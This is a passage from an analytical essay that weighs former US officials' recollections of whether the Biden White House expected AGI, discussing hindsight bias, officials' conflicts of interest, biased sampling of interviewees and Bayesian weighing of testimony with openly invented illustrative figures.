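| December 2024, in office | Buchanan, to CSIS | He has long been convinced that computing power matters | None; he avoids the subject |
| January 2025, in office | Sullivan, to Axios | The next few years will be decisive | None |
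| March 2025, after office | Buchanan, to Klein | AGI, or transformative AI, is likely | By January 2029 or by 2030, depending on the write-up |
| Summer 2025, after office | Sullivan, to Labenz | Powerful AI within a couple of years is a distinct possibility | Declines to give one |
| Late 2025, after office | Buchanan, to ChinaTalk | His hypotheses from 2021 have come true | None |

The only forecast of AGI in the table dates from after Buchanan left office. The table also has a gap from the summer of 2020 to June 2024, a period that includes the chip controls, the release of ChatGPT and the Situation Room exercise. Sullivan gave a speech on technology in September 2022, but it doesn't show when he expected AGI. The evidence for what the two men believed about AGI in the years interviewers ask about most therefore comes almost entirely from memory.

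### Before and after the "AGI era"

Hindsight bias can occur only after something has happened, or after a person believes it has. AGI had not arrived when Buchanan talked to Klein in March 2025, so its arrival couldn't have distorted his memory, and he was making a forecast anyway. Hindsight could have affected what he remembered about AI's progress up to then, such as how sure he had been in 2021 that more computing power would keep improving models.

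A distorted memory of past progress can still make someone overconfident about the future. Fischhoff and Beyth imagine a person who gives an event a 30% chance, sees it happen and remembers having said 50%. They suggest that this person may learn too little from the surprise, though they had not shown that this happens. Similarly, an official who wrongly remembers expecting ChatGPT could be too confident that AGI will arrive by 2029. Buchanan's 2020 article shows that at least some of his confidence is justified.

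By late 2026, officials had more reason to think they knew the outcome. OpenAI's president had suggested in September that the world was now in the AGI era, although others disputed this. Hindsight bias could affect officials on either side of the dispute, because Fischhoff and Beyth measured it against what each student believed had happened, and the students often disagreed with one another and with the press. An official who thinks AGI has arrived will probably remember having expected it more than they did, while one who thinks the newest models fall short may remember having been more doubtful than they were.

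These two errors may not cancel out. In the Nixon experiment, the bias was clear for events that the students believed had happened and weak for events they believed had not. If officials are like those students, they will, on the whole, remember expecting AGI more strongly than they did.

This makes the date of an interview important. Buchanan and Collins's book is due in November 2026, and they had probably written most of it before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Buchanan gave interviews after the release. If in those interviews he recalls having been surer about AGI than the book suggests, the book is probably the better guide to what he thought in office.

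Listeners can have the same bias. Experts were divided in October 2024, but listeners who know how quickly AI improved may think the improvement was obvious all along, and that an official who described the division at the time missed it. An interviewer could get a more useful answer by asking officials what surprised them most, and whether they have an email from the time that shows it.

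## What former officials stand to gain from their accounts

Even officials who remember events perfectly may have reasons to slant their accounts. They may want to defend what they did, embarrass their successors, sell a book, get another government job or keep a client happy. These motives don't all favor the same version of events, so a reader has to work out both whether an official has an interest and which version it favors.

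### Defending a record

Buchanan told ChinaTalk he was proud that the administration got some of its biggest actions done "before the whole world woke up". He meant the chip export controls, which did come out before ChatGPT, so some pride is justified. But a listener could easily conclude that he and his colleagues were already taking AGI seriously, which he didn't say.

Exaggerating how soon they expected AGI might make former officials look far-sighted, but it can also backfire. If Buchanan said that in 2022 he had thought AGI likely by 2028, someone would ask why the government did so little about it. If he said it had never crossed his mind, he would seem to have missed the most important part of his subject. The most comfortable account is that officials took AGI seriously, didn't know when it would come, and chose policies that made sense whether or not it came soon.

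That is very close to what he and Sullivan say. It may well be true, because sensible people who were honestly uncertain would say it. But an official who had barely thought about AGI would also be tempted to say it, so it doesn't help much in telling the honestly uncertain officials from those who had barely considered the question.

### Attacking a successor, selling a book and getting back in

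Sullivan often talks about AI while criticising Trump's chip policy. The Verge described him as "furious" in the headline of its January 2026 interview with him. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said his biggest concern about Trump's AI Action Plan was the gap between its language about denying China high-end computing power and the decision to let Nvidia sell China its H20 chip. He also wanted to limit chip sales to the Gulf states so that the largest training runs would stay in the United States.

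Selling chips to China looks worse the closer AGI is. A year of H20 sales is a modest mistake if AGI is twenty years away, but could decide who builds it first if AGI is two years away. Sullivan therefore has a reason to make AGI sound near and to say the controls were about frontier AI from the beginning. But he was already linking the restricted chips to frontier AI in October 2024, before there was a second Trump administration to criticise.

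He also told Labenz that the plan reflected a bipartisan consensus on several critical points, praised its handling of biological risks, and saw signs that Trump's White House was pushing agencies to adopt AI. He probably would have left those points out if he only wanted to criticize.

Buchanan and Collins have a reason to choose exciting scenes for their book. Without inventing anything, they can fill a chapter with one tense meeting and skip many dull ones in which nobody mentioned AGI. Inventing a scene would be risky because other people who were in the room could contradict them. The scenes in the book are therefore more likely to be atypical than made up.

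Hoping for another government job probably has the opposite effect. A Democrat who wants to serve the next president has reason not to sound eccentric about superintelligence, and even more reason not to reveal that a former colleague laughed at a warning. Neither Sullivan nor Buchanan says in these interviews that he wants to return to government, so the interviews provide no clear example of this.

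Speaking freely can hurt a former official. Ball, who drafted the action plan, now works at OpenAI as head of strategic futures. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (July 2026) reported that a senior Trump official and a key adviser had attacked his views on regulation, and that the quarrel could complicate the company's relationship with the government. A former official in his position has to consider both his old employer and his new one before speaking candidly.

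### Jobs with AI companies and their investors

Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that he did some advising for Anthropic "and other cyber and AI companies". He disclosed this while discussing an Anthropic report on Chinese hackers, and said he had no inside knowledge of it. Several months earlier, on 30 May, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* that Buchanan had been working for the company on safety and other issues.

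Less than three months earlier, Klein had told his listeners that Buchanan was worth hearing partly because no big AI lab was paying him to say that AGI was coming. Belshaw quotes the remark approvingly in *Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away*. Klein was probably right at the time, and Buchanan may have started with Anthropic in April or May. But someone who listens to the interview today will hear a reassurance that soon became outdated.

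Several of his former colleagues also joined AI companies or their investors:

- Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy, joined Anthropic in March 2025, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*.
- Tarun Chhabra, one of the five people Buchanan remembers from 2021, had joined Anthropic by the end of May 2025. USCC's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026), a biography for a congressional commission on China, gives his job as head of national security policy.
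- David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, is one of Anthropic's outside advisers on national security (Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*). Buchanan had named him to ChinaTalk as an intelligence leader who understood AI.
- Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technologies, went to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Axios' *Former top Biden cyber official joins VC firm Andreessen Horowitz* (2025) reported her first, part-time role in August 2025. She became a full-time partner in June 2026.

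Republicans, including Ball, have made similar moves. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026).

The timing doesn't fit very well with the idea that pay from Anthropic might push Buchanan towards earlier dates for AGI, though an AI company would generally like the public to think that its technology will soon be enormously powerful. He gave his only dated forecast in the interview in which Klein said no lab was paying him, and he gave no date to ChinaTalk or Practical AI after he had begun advising Anthropic. In March he could already have been hoping for the work, but there is no evidence of it.

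The belief may also have led to the job. Buchanan says a 2020 paper by the people who later founded Anthropic helped convince him about computing power. People who are persuaded by an argument are more likely to work with those who made it, and the company is more likely to want to hire them.

Buchanan's pay is a bigger concern when he talks about policy. Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep Biden's export controls, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Buchanan helped design those controls and still defends them. He also opposed Trump's deal to send chips to the Gulf, according to Albergotti's source. But in 2020, before Anthropic existed, he had already recommended considering chip restrictions.

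The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traces an older connection. Jason Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, under a law that let Georgetown keep paying Buchanan's salary with reimbursement from the government. The centre received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021.

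Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff. The article concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. That seems the most likely explanation here, and it doesn't make Buchanan's forecast less sincere. But his, Matheny's and Anthropic's views of AI had some of the same backers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no backers in common.

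Neuberger's case is more awkward because she worked on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which seems to have been the breaking point between the administration and Andreessen Horowitz, where she later became a partner. When she joined the firm, she told Axios (*Anne Neuberger joins a16z to lead global affairs*, 2026) that she knew about the rift and implied that she hadn't fully supported the order, because it concentrated on AI's risks and all but left out its benefits.

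She may have argued that inside the White House, but she made the remark nearly three years later, and it is what her new partners would like to hear. A 2023 memo recording her objections would settle the matter. Without one, her remark is poor evidence of how worried she or Biden's staff were about AI.

### Marc Andreessen's story

Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, tells the most dramatic story about the Biden White House. He met officials in May 2024, and in December he told the podcaster Bari Weiss that the meetings were "absolutely horrifying" and had played a key part in his decision to support Trump. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that he came away believing officials wanted the government to control AI and decide which companies would have a market. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire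 left a White House meeting last spring* quotes him telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had said there would be two or three AI companies and "we're just gonna control them". They supposedly also told him there was no point in founding an AI start-up because the government wouldn't let it succeed.

A government would be unlikely to attempt a plan this drastic unless it expected AI to become extraordinarily powerful, and probably soon. If Andreessen is right that the Biden White House was considering one, that would be strong evidence that it believed this. No former official has described such a plan.

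He had already discussed the meetings publicly in July 2024, two months after they took place, on the podcast he hosts with his partner Ben Horowitz. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a very hostile article, revisits that recording. The two men said they had met Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, as well as Sullivan and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. They complained about taxes and cryptocurrency as well as AI, according to Fortune (2024).

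Sam Altman, who had been at meetings of this kind, denied that officials had voiced any such plan (TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen’s description of AI meetings with Biden administration*). He isn't a neutral witness, because OpenAI would surely have been one of the two or three favoured companies. He may have attended different meetings from Andreessen, in which case both could be telling the truth.

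The officials' side has to come mostly from things they said on other occasions. In January 2024, the White House held a listening session on AI and competition with staff from the National Security Council and the science office, and said afterwards that it was committed to promoting competition (White House, 2024). Officials secretly planning a cartel would have said the same in public, so this is fairly weak evidence against Andreessen's account. Sullivan told Axios in January 2025 that Andreessen had made a fair point about the benefits of American AI abroad, which at least suggests that their conversations weren't all threats.

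Two months later, Klein raised Andreessen's criticism with Buchanan and remarked that Buchanan kept describing an administration that had done very little to hold AI back. Buchanan then defended having no detailed plan for 2027 or 2028. If the administration had already decided which companies would survive, it would have had at least the start of a plan.

A misunderstanding could explain most of this. Suppose an official said that soon only three companies would be able to afford to train the best models, and that the government would have to watch them closely. An investor in start-ups might well hear this as "we will allow only three companies".

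Andreessen had plenty to gain from telling the story his way. His firm invests in AI start-ups, and an account in which Trump saved them from Biden flatters a president whose support is very useful to him. By February 2026, top White House officials were regularly calling his firm first when they considered moves that could affect AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). Andreessen now sits on the president's council of science advisers (CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*) and on a Pentagon board. The form on which such advisers list their investments is confidential (The Next Web's *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs*).

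Others have used the story too. In March 2026, conservatives revived the clip of him talking to Weiss, this time to attack Anthropic for hiring Biden's officials (MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026)).

None of this shows that he lied, and he probably did leave those meetings alarmed. But he stood to gain from the story, and Altman, who had been at similar meetings, disputes it. His account supports at most the conclusion that some officials expected a few companies to dominate AI, which they could have expected without believing in AGI.

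### If they expected AGI, why did they do so little?

Whatever officials say now, they can't easily change what they did. Critics can therefore argue from their inaction:

1. Officials who expected AGI within four years would have acted drastically.
2. Biden's officials did not act drastically.
3. So they did not expect AGI within four years.

One commenter in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, an online forum's discussion of Klein's interview, puts this bluntly. The commenter writes that anyone who believed what the AI companies say about their own plans would want to nationalise or ban the work at once, and concludes that the government "hasn't a clue". The commenter doubts that AGI is near but thinks that even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 would justify drastic action, so an official can't answer the argument just by saying they were unsure.

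The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and the second mostly is. Buchanan can fairly call cutting China off from the best chips a very big step. But the controls restrained a rival rather than the American companies most likely to build AGI. At home, the administration relied mostly on voluntary commitments and mandatory reporting of safety tests.

The first premise is the weak one. Buchanan told Klein that policymakers need some humility, because they should understand what they are doing before they do it. He saw no contradiction between expecting a transformative technology "pretty soon" and having no 14-point plan for it. This answers the commenter quite well. According to a Lawfare critique of a forecast with a similarly short timeline, nationalising AI companies, shutting out foreign researchers or banning large models could stifle the research that might make AI safe. An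 official could think AGI was 70% likely by 2028 and still expect such measures to make things worse.

This answer is weaker against critics who ask only that the government prepare. Lawyers could have drafted an emergency power to halt a training run and kept it in reserve, and little would have been lost if AGI never came. Sullivan told Labenz that the government should develop tools of this kind and decide later whether to use them. If he thought so in office, some drafts ought to exist. They may well be secret, but he and Buchanan don't mention any.

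Buchanan also told Klein that AGI "was not going to arrive during our time in office", so the administration was laying a foundation for the next team. That explanation fits only the administration's last few weeks. Until the November 2024 election, he and his colleagues had to allow for a Democratic victory, which might have kept many of them in their jobs until January 2029. Buchanan thought AGI would probably have arrived by then.

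His remark concedes something to the critics. If he always thought AGI wouldn't come before January 2025, then he didn't expect it within four years when he took office in 2021. The argument is only worth having about 2023 and 2024, when he might have expected it within the next four years.

Nobody else had an agreed remedy either. Klein complained to Buchanan that people who warn about AGI become "a little hazy" when someone asks what to do, and Lee made much the same point in the title of his article ten days later. This defence is stronger than the one about time because it also applies to people with no record to protect, since many researchers who sincerely expected AGI by 2028 couldn't agree on any law they wanted.

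Sullivan also blames Congress, which he expects to act only after real-world harm, as it did when it passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He is probably right that Congress would have refused to pass a law based on a forecast. But a refused request leaves a record, such as a draft bill or a hostile hearing, and neither he nor Buchanan describes asking for emergency powers over AGI.

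The Trump White House's change of course in 2026 is the best reason to doubt the first premise. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how advisers who had mocked fears about AI quietly revived a Biden-era idea, government review of powerful models before release. They acted on a demonstration after dismissing forecasts. If governments usually work like that, officials who believed a forecast in 2023 could easily have done nothing, because they did not yet have anything alarming enough to show their colleagues.

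The argument has some value, though it fails as a proof. If most senior officials had thought in 2023 that AGI was likely by 2028, some of them would have proposed extreme measures and been overruled. They would remember that, and would have every reason to mention it now. Buchanan remembers wanting tougher chip controls, but doesn't remember anyone proposing that the government take control of an AI company. This counts against the idea that officials widely believed in near-term AGI, but hardly at all against the idea that one adviser with no power to nationalise anything believed in it.

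#### Whether talk of AGI is itself the motive

The AI Now Institute argues that talk of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI systems affect people's lives, because everyone is waiting for something bigger. It says the talk also keeps investors paying for ever larger data centres. In its view, frightening predictions work as well as hopeful ones, since both make AI sound all-powerful, and fear that China will build AGI first becomes a reason to help American companies. The institute says the Biden and Trump administrations both acted as the industry's "chief enabler".

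If this is right, an official who says on a podcast that AGI is coming helps AI companies whether or not they pay him. He also helps himself, because an audience thinking about superintelligence is less likely to ask what he did about landlords' software or faked images.

The institute is surely right that companies benefit, but they can benefit from a true forecast as easily as from a false one. To show that AGI was far off, the institute cites an early 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. AI has improved so much since then that the survey is now a poor guide.

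People who call AGI a sales pitch have interests of their own. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, noted that Sacks's dismissal of safety warnings as a commercial tactic was convenient for those who wanted AI to go faster. The AI Now Institute wants governments to regulate existing systems, which would be easier if officials stopped thinking about AGI.

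### Admissions that cost the speaker something

When almost every witness has an interest, the most useful statements are those that go against the speaker's own interest, because someone who shades the truth to look good would not make up a story that makes them look bad. American courts sometimes accept a second-hand report of a statement if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

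Sullivan's remark that he used AI tools much less in office than he does now is a good example of a damaging admission. It means he fell short of his own standard for leading on AI, and no interviewer could have found that out if he hadn't admitted it, so the remark is very likely true. However, it doesn't show when he expected AGI, and a damaging admission doesn't make the rest of an interview more believable.

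Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't change much about the chip controls "except to say I would have loved to do even more, even faster". He added that he would have pushed harder had he known how correct the theory was. This is his main regret, and it implies that his advice was right and that other people were too slow to take it. An official could say the same without losing anything, whether his record was spotless or terrible, so it doesn't qualify as an admission against his own interest.

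He made a better admission a moment earlier, when he said that the 2022 rules, which he had helped to write, should have used the chip performance measure that the government adopted only in 2023. He also conceded that the administration had barely begun to work out how AI should change the intelligence agencies, though he partly blamed the technology.

Rishi Sunak's wish that he had done more on AI seems only partly self-serving. He regrets not doing more of something he is proud of, but as prime minister he had much less excuse than an adviser for blaming someone above him.

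Former officials sometimes accuse others while appearing to admit a mistake. When Sullivan told The Verge that his planners had never imagined the United States rolling back its own export controls, he admitted a gap in their scenarios, but he also implied that Trump had done something too foolish for anyone to predict.

None of these officials has made the kind of admission that would reveal most about how seriously their governments took AGI. An official might admit, for example, that someone persuaded them in 2023 that AGI was likely by 2028, but that they let the matter drop because of the war in Ukraine. Or they might admit that they thought the idea was silly until autumn 2024 and have been catching up since. Either admission would be credible because it would embarrass the official who made it.

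## How representative the witnesses are and how to weigh them together

The American government employs millions of people, but the public accounts of what it thought about AGI come from perhaps a dozen former officials. Even if they were all honest and remembered everything correctly, their accounts could still mislead if officials with a different story never spoke publicly.

### From a government to a guest list

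Accounts from officials who worked on AI make belief in near-term AGI look more common in government than it was. Most federal officials had no professional reason to form a view about AGI. Those who chose to work on AI were more likely to think it would change the world, which is why Ball refused to guess what share of his colleagues thought so. They also had more access to the AI companies and could repeatedly hear Sam Altman or Dario Amodei explain where AI was heading, while an official who spent 2023 working on Ukraine probably never heard either of them do so.

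Nearly all of Biden's political appointees left in January 2025, so believers in near-term AGI were about as likely to leave as doubters. Career officials mostly stayed, and they can't speak freely. Few of the Pentagon and intelligence staff whom Buchanan remembers as unimpressed by talk of AI give podcast interviews, which also makes belief in near-term AGI look more common. Trump's advisers have left for such different reasons that it is hard to say which way their departures skew the sample.

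Secrecy, by contrast, may make the government look less prepared in the interviews than it was. The clearest sign that a government took AGI seriously would be a detailed plan for its arrival, and such a plan would very likely be secret. Sullivan can say that officials held an exercise on an AI race, but not how it ended. Someone who had spent 2024 working out how to seize a data centre in an emergency couldn't mention it at all.

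Some former officials who could talk would rather not, because their accounts would embarrass them. By late 2026, those who dismissed language models in 2022 have more reason to stay quiet than those who saw them coming, whose accounts are flattering. This again skews the available accounts toward officials who took near-term AGI seriously, although those who expected AGI and did nothing about it also have a reason to stay quiet.

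Hosts then choose speakers from among the officials willing to talk. When Sullivan spoke at Harvard in October 2026, The Harvard Crimson reported, he shared the stage with Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank devoted to American technological competitiveness. Panelists at such events are unlikely to say that their department never considered AGI. Hosts also invite sceptics, because they like an argument, and Horowitz has had several chances to explain why he doubts that AGI is close. The officials who go unheard are mostly those who were indifferent to the subject, and they may well have been the majority.

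Several modest biases can combine into a large one. Suppose 20 of the 200 policy officials on a White House staff expected AGI within five years, and half of those 20 worked on AI, compared with 10% of the others. Of those who worked on AI, 40% of the believers and 20% of the others were willing to talk afterwards, and podcast hosts invited half of the willing believers and a quarter of the willing others. About two believers and one other official would end up on a podcast. A listener who took them as typical would conclude that two-thirds of the staff had expected AGI within five years, when only 10% had. These numbers are invented, but none of the individual biases is implausible.

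### What interviews with insiders can establish

For some questions this skew hardly matters. Political scientists who want to know why a government made a particular decision often use process tracing, in which they reconstruct the steps that led to the decision and test rival explanations against the evidence. Tansey (2007), in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing*, argues that they should seek out the people who were most involved rather than choose interviewees at random, because they aren't trying to generalise about politicians as a whole.

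By that standard, Sullivan and Buchanan are excellent witnesses to the chip export controls. A random sample of 1,000 federal employees would probably include nobody who had attended a meeting about the controls. But they are poor witnesses to how widely officials believed in near-term AGI, because their part of government was not typical of the whole.

Podcasts also fall short of what Tansey recommends. A researcher studying the 2022 Situation Room exercise would try to get the attendance list and interview the people on it, starting with those who designed the scenarios. They would want someone from the Energy or Commerce Department who could say whether AGI was the subject of the exercise or only came up briefly at the end. A podcast host doesn't need to do this, because one former national security adviser is enough for an episode.

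Interviews are most useful for finding out how people dealt with one another and what they thought they were doing, as Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo point out in *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*. Buchanan's story about explaining AI to busy superiors is valuable evidence of this kind, since no document would show it. Interviews are much worse for establishing dates or how likely an event seemed to someone three years earlier.

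### How far one remark should move a listener

Testimony has a likelihood ratio, just as a policy does. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, explain how to use such ratios when studying a single case. Their method relies on Bayes' rule, which says how to change a belief in response to evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

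In their version, the ratio compares the claim with a specific rival explanation.

Fairfield and Charman recommend treating testimony as the fact that a particular person said a particular thing. In one of their examples, a president's adviser says that Congress agreed to negotiate over a pension reform after the president warned the public that the money would run out. The rival explanation is that the president's chief of staff bribed members of Congress. The adviser might tell the same story either way, so a researcher has to ask how likely it is that he would tell it if there had been bribes.

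The same question applies to the claim that senior White House officials planned for AGI by 2028, meaning that they had staff work out what to do if it arrived. The rival explanation is that they heard about AGI and found it interesting but did not plan for it. The probabilities that follow are invented.

A listener is 40% confident in the claim, which is odds of 2 to 3, or about 0.67. A former official then says, "We took it seriously." Suppose the probability of an official saying this is 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. The second figure is high because an official could honestly say it after only forty minutes of polite attention like Ellen Marsh's. The remark is therefore 1.6 times as likely if the claim is true (0.8 divided by 0.5). Multiplying 0.67 by 1.6 gives odds of about 1.07, which is a probability of 52%.

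If a second official says the same thing, and has formed that impression independently, the listener multiplies by 1.6 again and reaches 63%.

Now suppose the listener hears from no officials but finds a memo dated 2023 about preparing for AGI by 2028. The chance of finding one might be 0.3 if the claim is true, since officials do some of their planning in conversation and keep much of what they write secret. It might be 0.03 if the claim is false, since an aide could write such a memo that no one reads. The ratio of 10 raises the listener's probability from the original 40% to 87%. It would take five independent officials, each saying "we took it seriously", to raise it as far.

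Fairfield and Charman suggest measuring the strength of evidence in decibels. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, and each further factor of ten adds another 10. They regard about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, as decisive, so even the memo falls well short. The statement "we took it seriously" provides about 2 decibels of evidence, which is less than the smallest change in loudness that people notice, about 3 decibels.

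The strength of the remark also depends on the rival explanation. Fairfield and Charman imagine investigators finding a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. If nobody senior had heard of AGI, the probability of an official saying "we took it seriously" might be only 0.1. If that were the alternative to planning, the remark would raise the listener's confidence that there was planning from 40% to 84%. The remark probably impresses people because they compare planning with complete ignorance, which was not very likely by 2024.

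### When witnesses share a story

If the second official is a colleague who only repeats the first one's story, the listener should stay at 52%. Goldman (2001) proves this in *Experts*, as part of an argument about how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. When two people agree, the combined ratio is the first person's ratio multiplied by a second one, which is the probability that the second person agrees with the first if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they agree if it is false. Someone who is equally likely to agree in both cases has a ratio of 1, so their agreement adds nothing.

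This holds even if the colleague doesn't always repeat the story. Goldman shows that it makes no difference whether they would repeat it 80% of the time or 40%, as long as they would repeat it equally often if it were false. Their agreement adds evidence only if they are better placed to notice when the first person is wrong, for example because they attended the meetings themselves or looked hard for holes in the first person's reasons before agreeing.

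Most colleagues are somewhere in between. Suppose the second official attended some of the meetings but has often discussed them with the first official since. The second might agree with the first with a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.75 if it is false. That likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises the listener's probability that the claim is true from 52% to 56%.

Fairfield and Charman faced this problem in a study of why Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy for the rich in 2005. A finance ministry official and the former president both told Fairfield that the opposition had trapped itself by complaining about inequality. She and Charman counted the two interviews as one piece of evidence, because people at the top of a government talk to each other and come to share an explanation. They gave the interviews a joint ratio of 10, partly because they trusted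 the informants' knowledge and sincerity. The informants had also described a specific mechanism, which is missing when a former official says only that "we took it seriously."

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, says that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that the proof depends on an assumption Goldman isn't entitled to make. He offers a qualified defence of giving weight to the number of people who agree. A follower's agreement can be evidence. If Buchanan's colleagues adopted his view of computing power after comparing his record with other people's, their agreement would reflect a judgment about his reliability, even if none of them checked his reasoning. That would help show that he was right about computing power, but not what the White House planned.

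The main witnesses to the Biden White House are far from independent of one another. Buchanan worked for Sullivan and wrote a book with Collins. Sullivan is still the only witness to have described the Situation Room exercise, and an official who confirms it now may have read about it first. Horowitz, who worked in another department, is more independent but was further from the decisions.

### What silence is worth

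Fewer people have mentioned White House planning for AGI than one might expect if it had happened, but any officials involved would have had reasons to keep it quiet. Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, advise researchers to look for such reasons before counting missing evidence against a claim. The plans would have been secret, a leak could have alarmed the public or China, and in 2022 the subject would have sounded ridiculous to many of the officials' colleagues.

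In the example of the invented memo, if a listener had a 0.3 chance of finding it when the claim was true and a 0.03 chance when it was false, failing to find it would lower their confidence from 40% to about 32%. But White House records usually stay closed for years, so for someone looking in December 2026, the chances might be closer to 0.03 and 0.003. Finding the memo would still be ten times as likely if the claim was true, but failing to find it would lower the listener's confidence only to about 39%. When records are secret, then, failing to find a document is almost no evidence against a claim, but finding one is still just as strong evidence for it.

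A former official's silence is stronger evidence when they had a reason to talk and little to stop them. Former officials can usually describe an argument they lost in general terms without revealing a secret. Neither Buchanan nor Sullivan recalls anyone pressing for emergency powers over AGI, and this is therefore stronger evidence than the fact that no memo has appeared. The silence of officials whom nobody has interviewed is almost no evidence at all.

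### Whether the numbers are arbitrary

One could object that this calculation rests on guesses. Nobody has measured how often officials who planned nothing say "we took it seriously", and a slightly different guess would have given a different answer. Zaks goes further in *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2020), arguing that Bayesian process tracing, as researchers currently practise it, introduces more bias than it corrects.

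Fairfield and Charman concede much of this. They write that in qualitative research nobody can specify the probabilities unambiguously, and that numbers may only hide the vagueness of words behind false precision. Their full analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. They also found that students' reasoning can get worse before it gets better. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book, Bennett (2022) passes on the best reply, that researchers have to make these judgments anyway and the numbers let other people see them.

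Varying the numbers shows which conclusions depend on them. The table below gives the results for three listeners who start with different levels of confidence.

| Confidence at the start | After one remark | After two independent remarks | After the memo alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 39% | 71% |
| 40% | 52% | 63% | 87% |
| 60% | 71% | 79% | 94% |

The three listeners disagree about as much after hearing one remark as they did before. The memo greatly reduces their disagreement, and all three end up thinking the claim is probably true.

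The ratios can vary too. After hearing "we took it seriously", the middle listener reaches only 43% if 70% of officials who planned nothing would still say it, and 64% if just 30% would. So whether one remark makes the claim more likely than not depends entirely on a guess about that share. If the chance of finding a memo when the claim is false is 0.1 instead of 0.03, the memo still brings the listener to 67%, slightly above the remark's 64%. The ranking of the two kinds of evidence is much more secure than any of the percentages.

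The method is most dangerous when someone multiplies many weak ratios together. If eight officials each said "we took it seriously" and their accounts were independent, a listener's confidence would rise from 40% to 97%. But if all eight had worked in the same few offices and heard the same briefings, their accounts would not be independent, and multiplying the ratios would make the listener nearly certain based on a phrase that could describe a single forty-minute meeting.

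### Grading the evidence

The grades below rate how well each piece of evidence supports the claim that senior White House officials under Biden planned for AGI within about five years. "Weak" means a likelihood ratio below about 2, "moderate" means roughly 2 to 5, and "strong" means about 10 or more. These are rough judgments, and evidence that is weak for this claim can be very good evidence for other claims.

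| Kind of evidence | Example | What it shows best | Strength for this claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal record from the time | A 2022 agenda or memo that mentions AGI | What officials discussed, and when | Strong, if one surfaces |
| First-hand memory of a specific event | Sullivan on the Situation Room exercise | That officials worked through an AI race | Moderate |
| Statement made in office | Sullivan's October 2024 speech | What he was willing to say at the time | Weak |
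| Writing from before office | Buchanan's 2020 article | That he already thought computing power mattered | Weak |
| Published rule or order | The chip controls and the 2024 memorandum | What the government did | Weak |
| General recollection | "We took it seriously" | That the official had heard the claim | Weak |
| Admission that costs the speaker something | Sullivan's limited use of AI tools in office | The fact admitted | Weak, because it is about something else |
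| Outsider's account of motives | Ball on Biden's team | How the White House looked to its critics | Weak |
| Agreement from a close colleague | Collins agreeing with Buchanan | That the two share an explanation | Almost none beyond the first account |
| Silence about secret plans | No memo has appeared | How well the government keeps secrets | Almost none |
| Silence about lost arguments | Nobody recalls pressing for emergency powers over AGI | That few people, if any, pressed for them | Weak, and against the claim |
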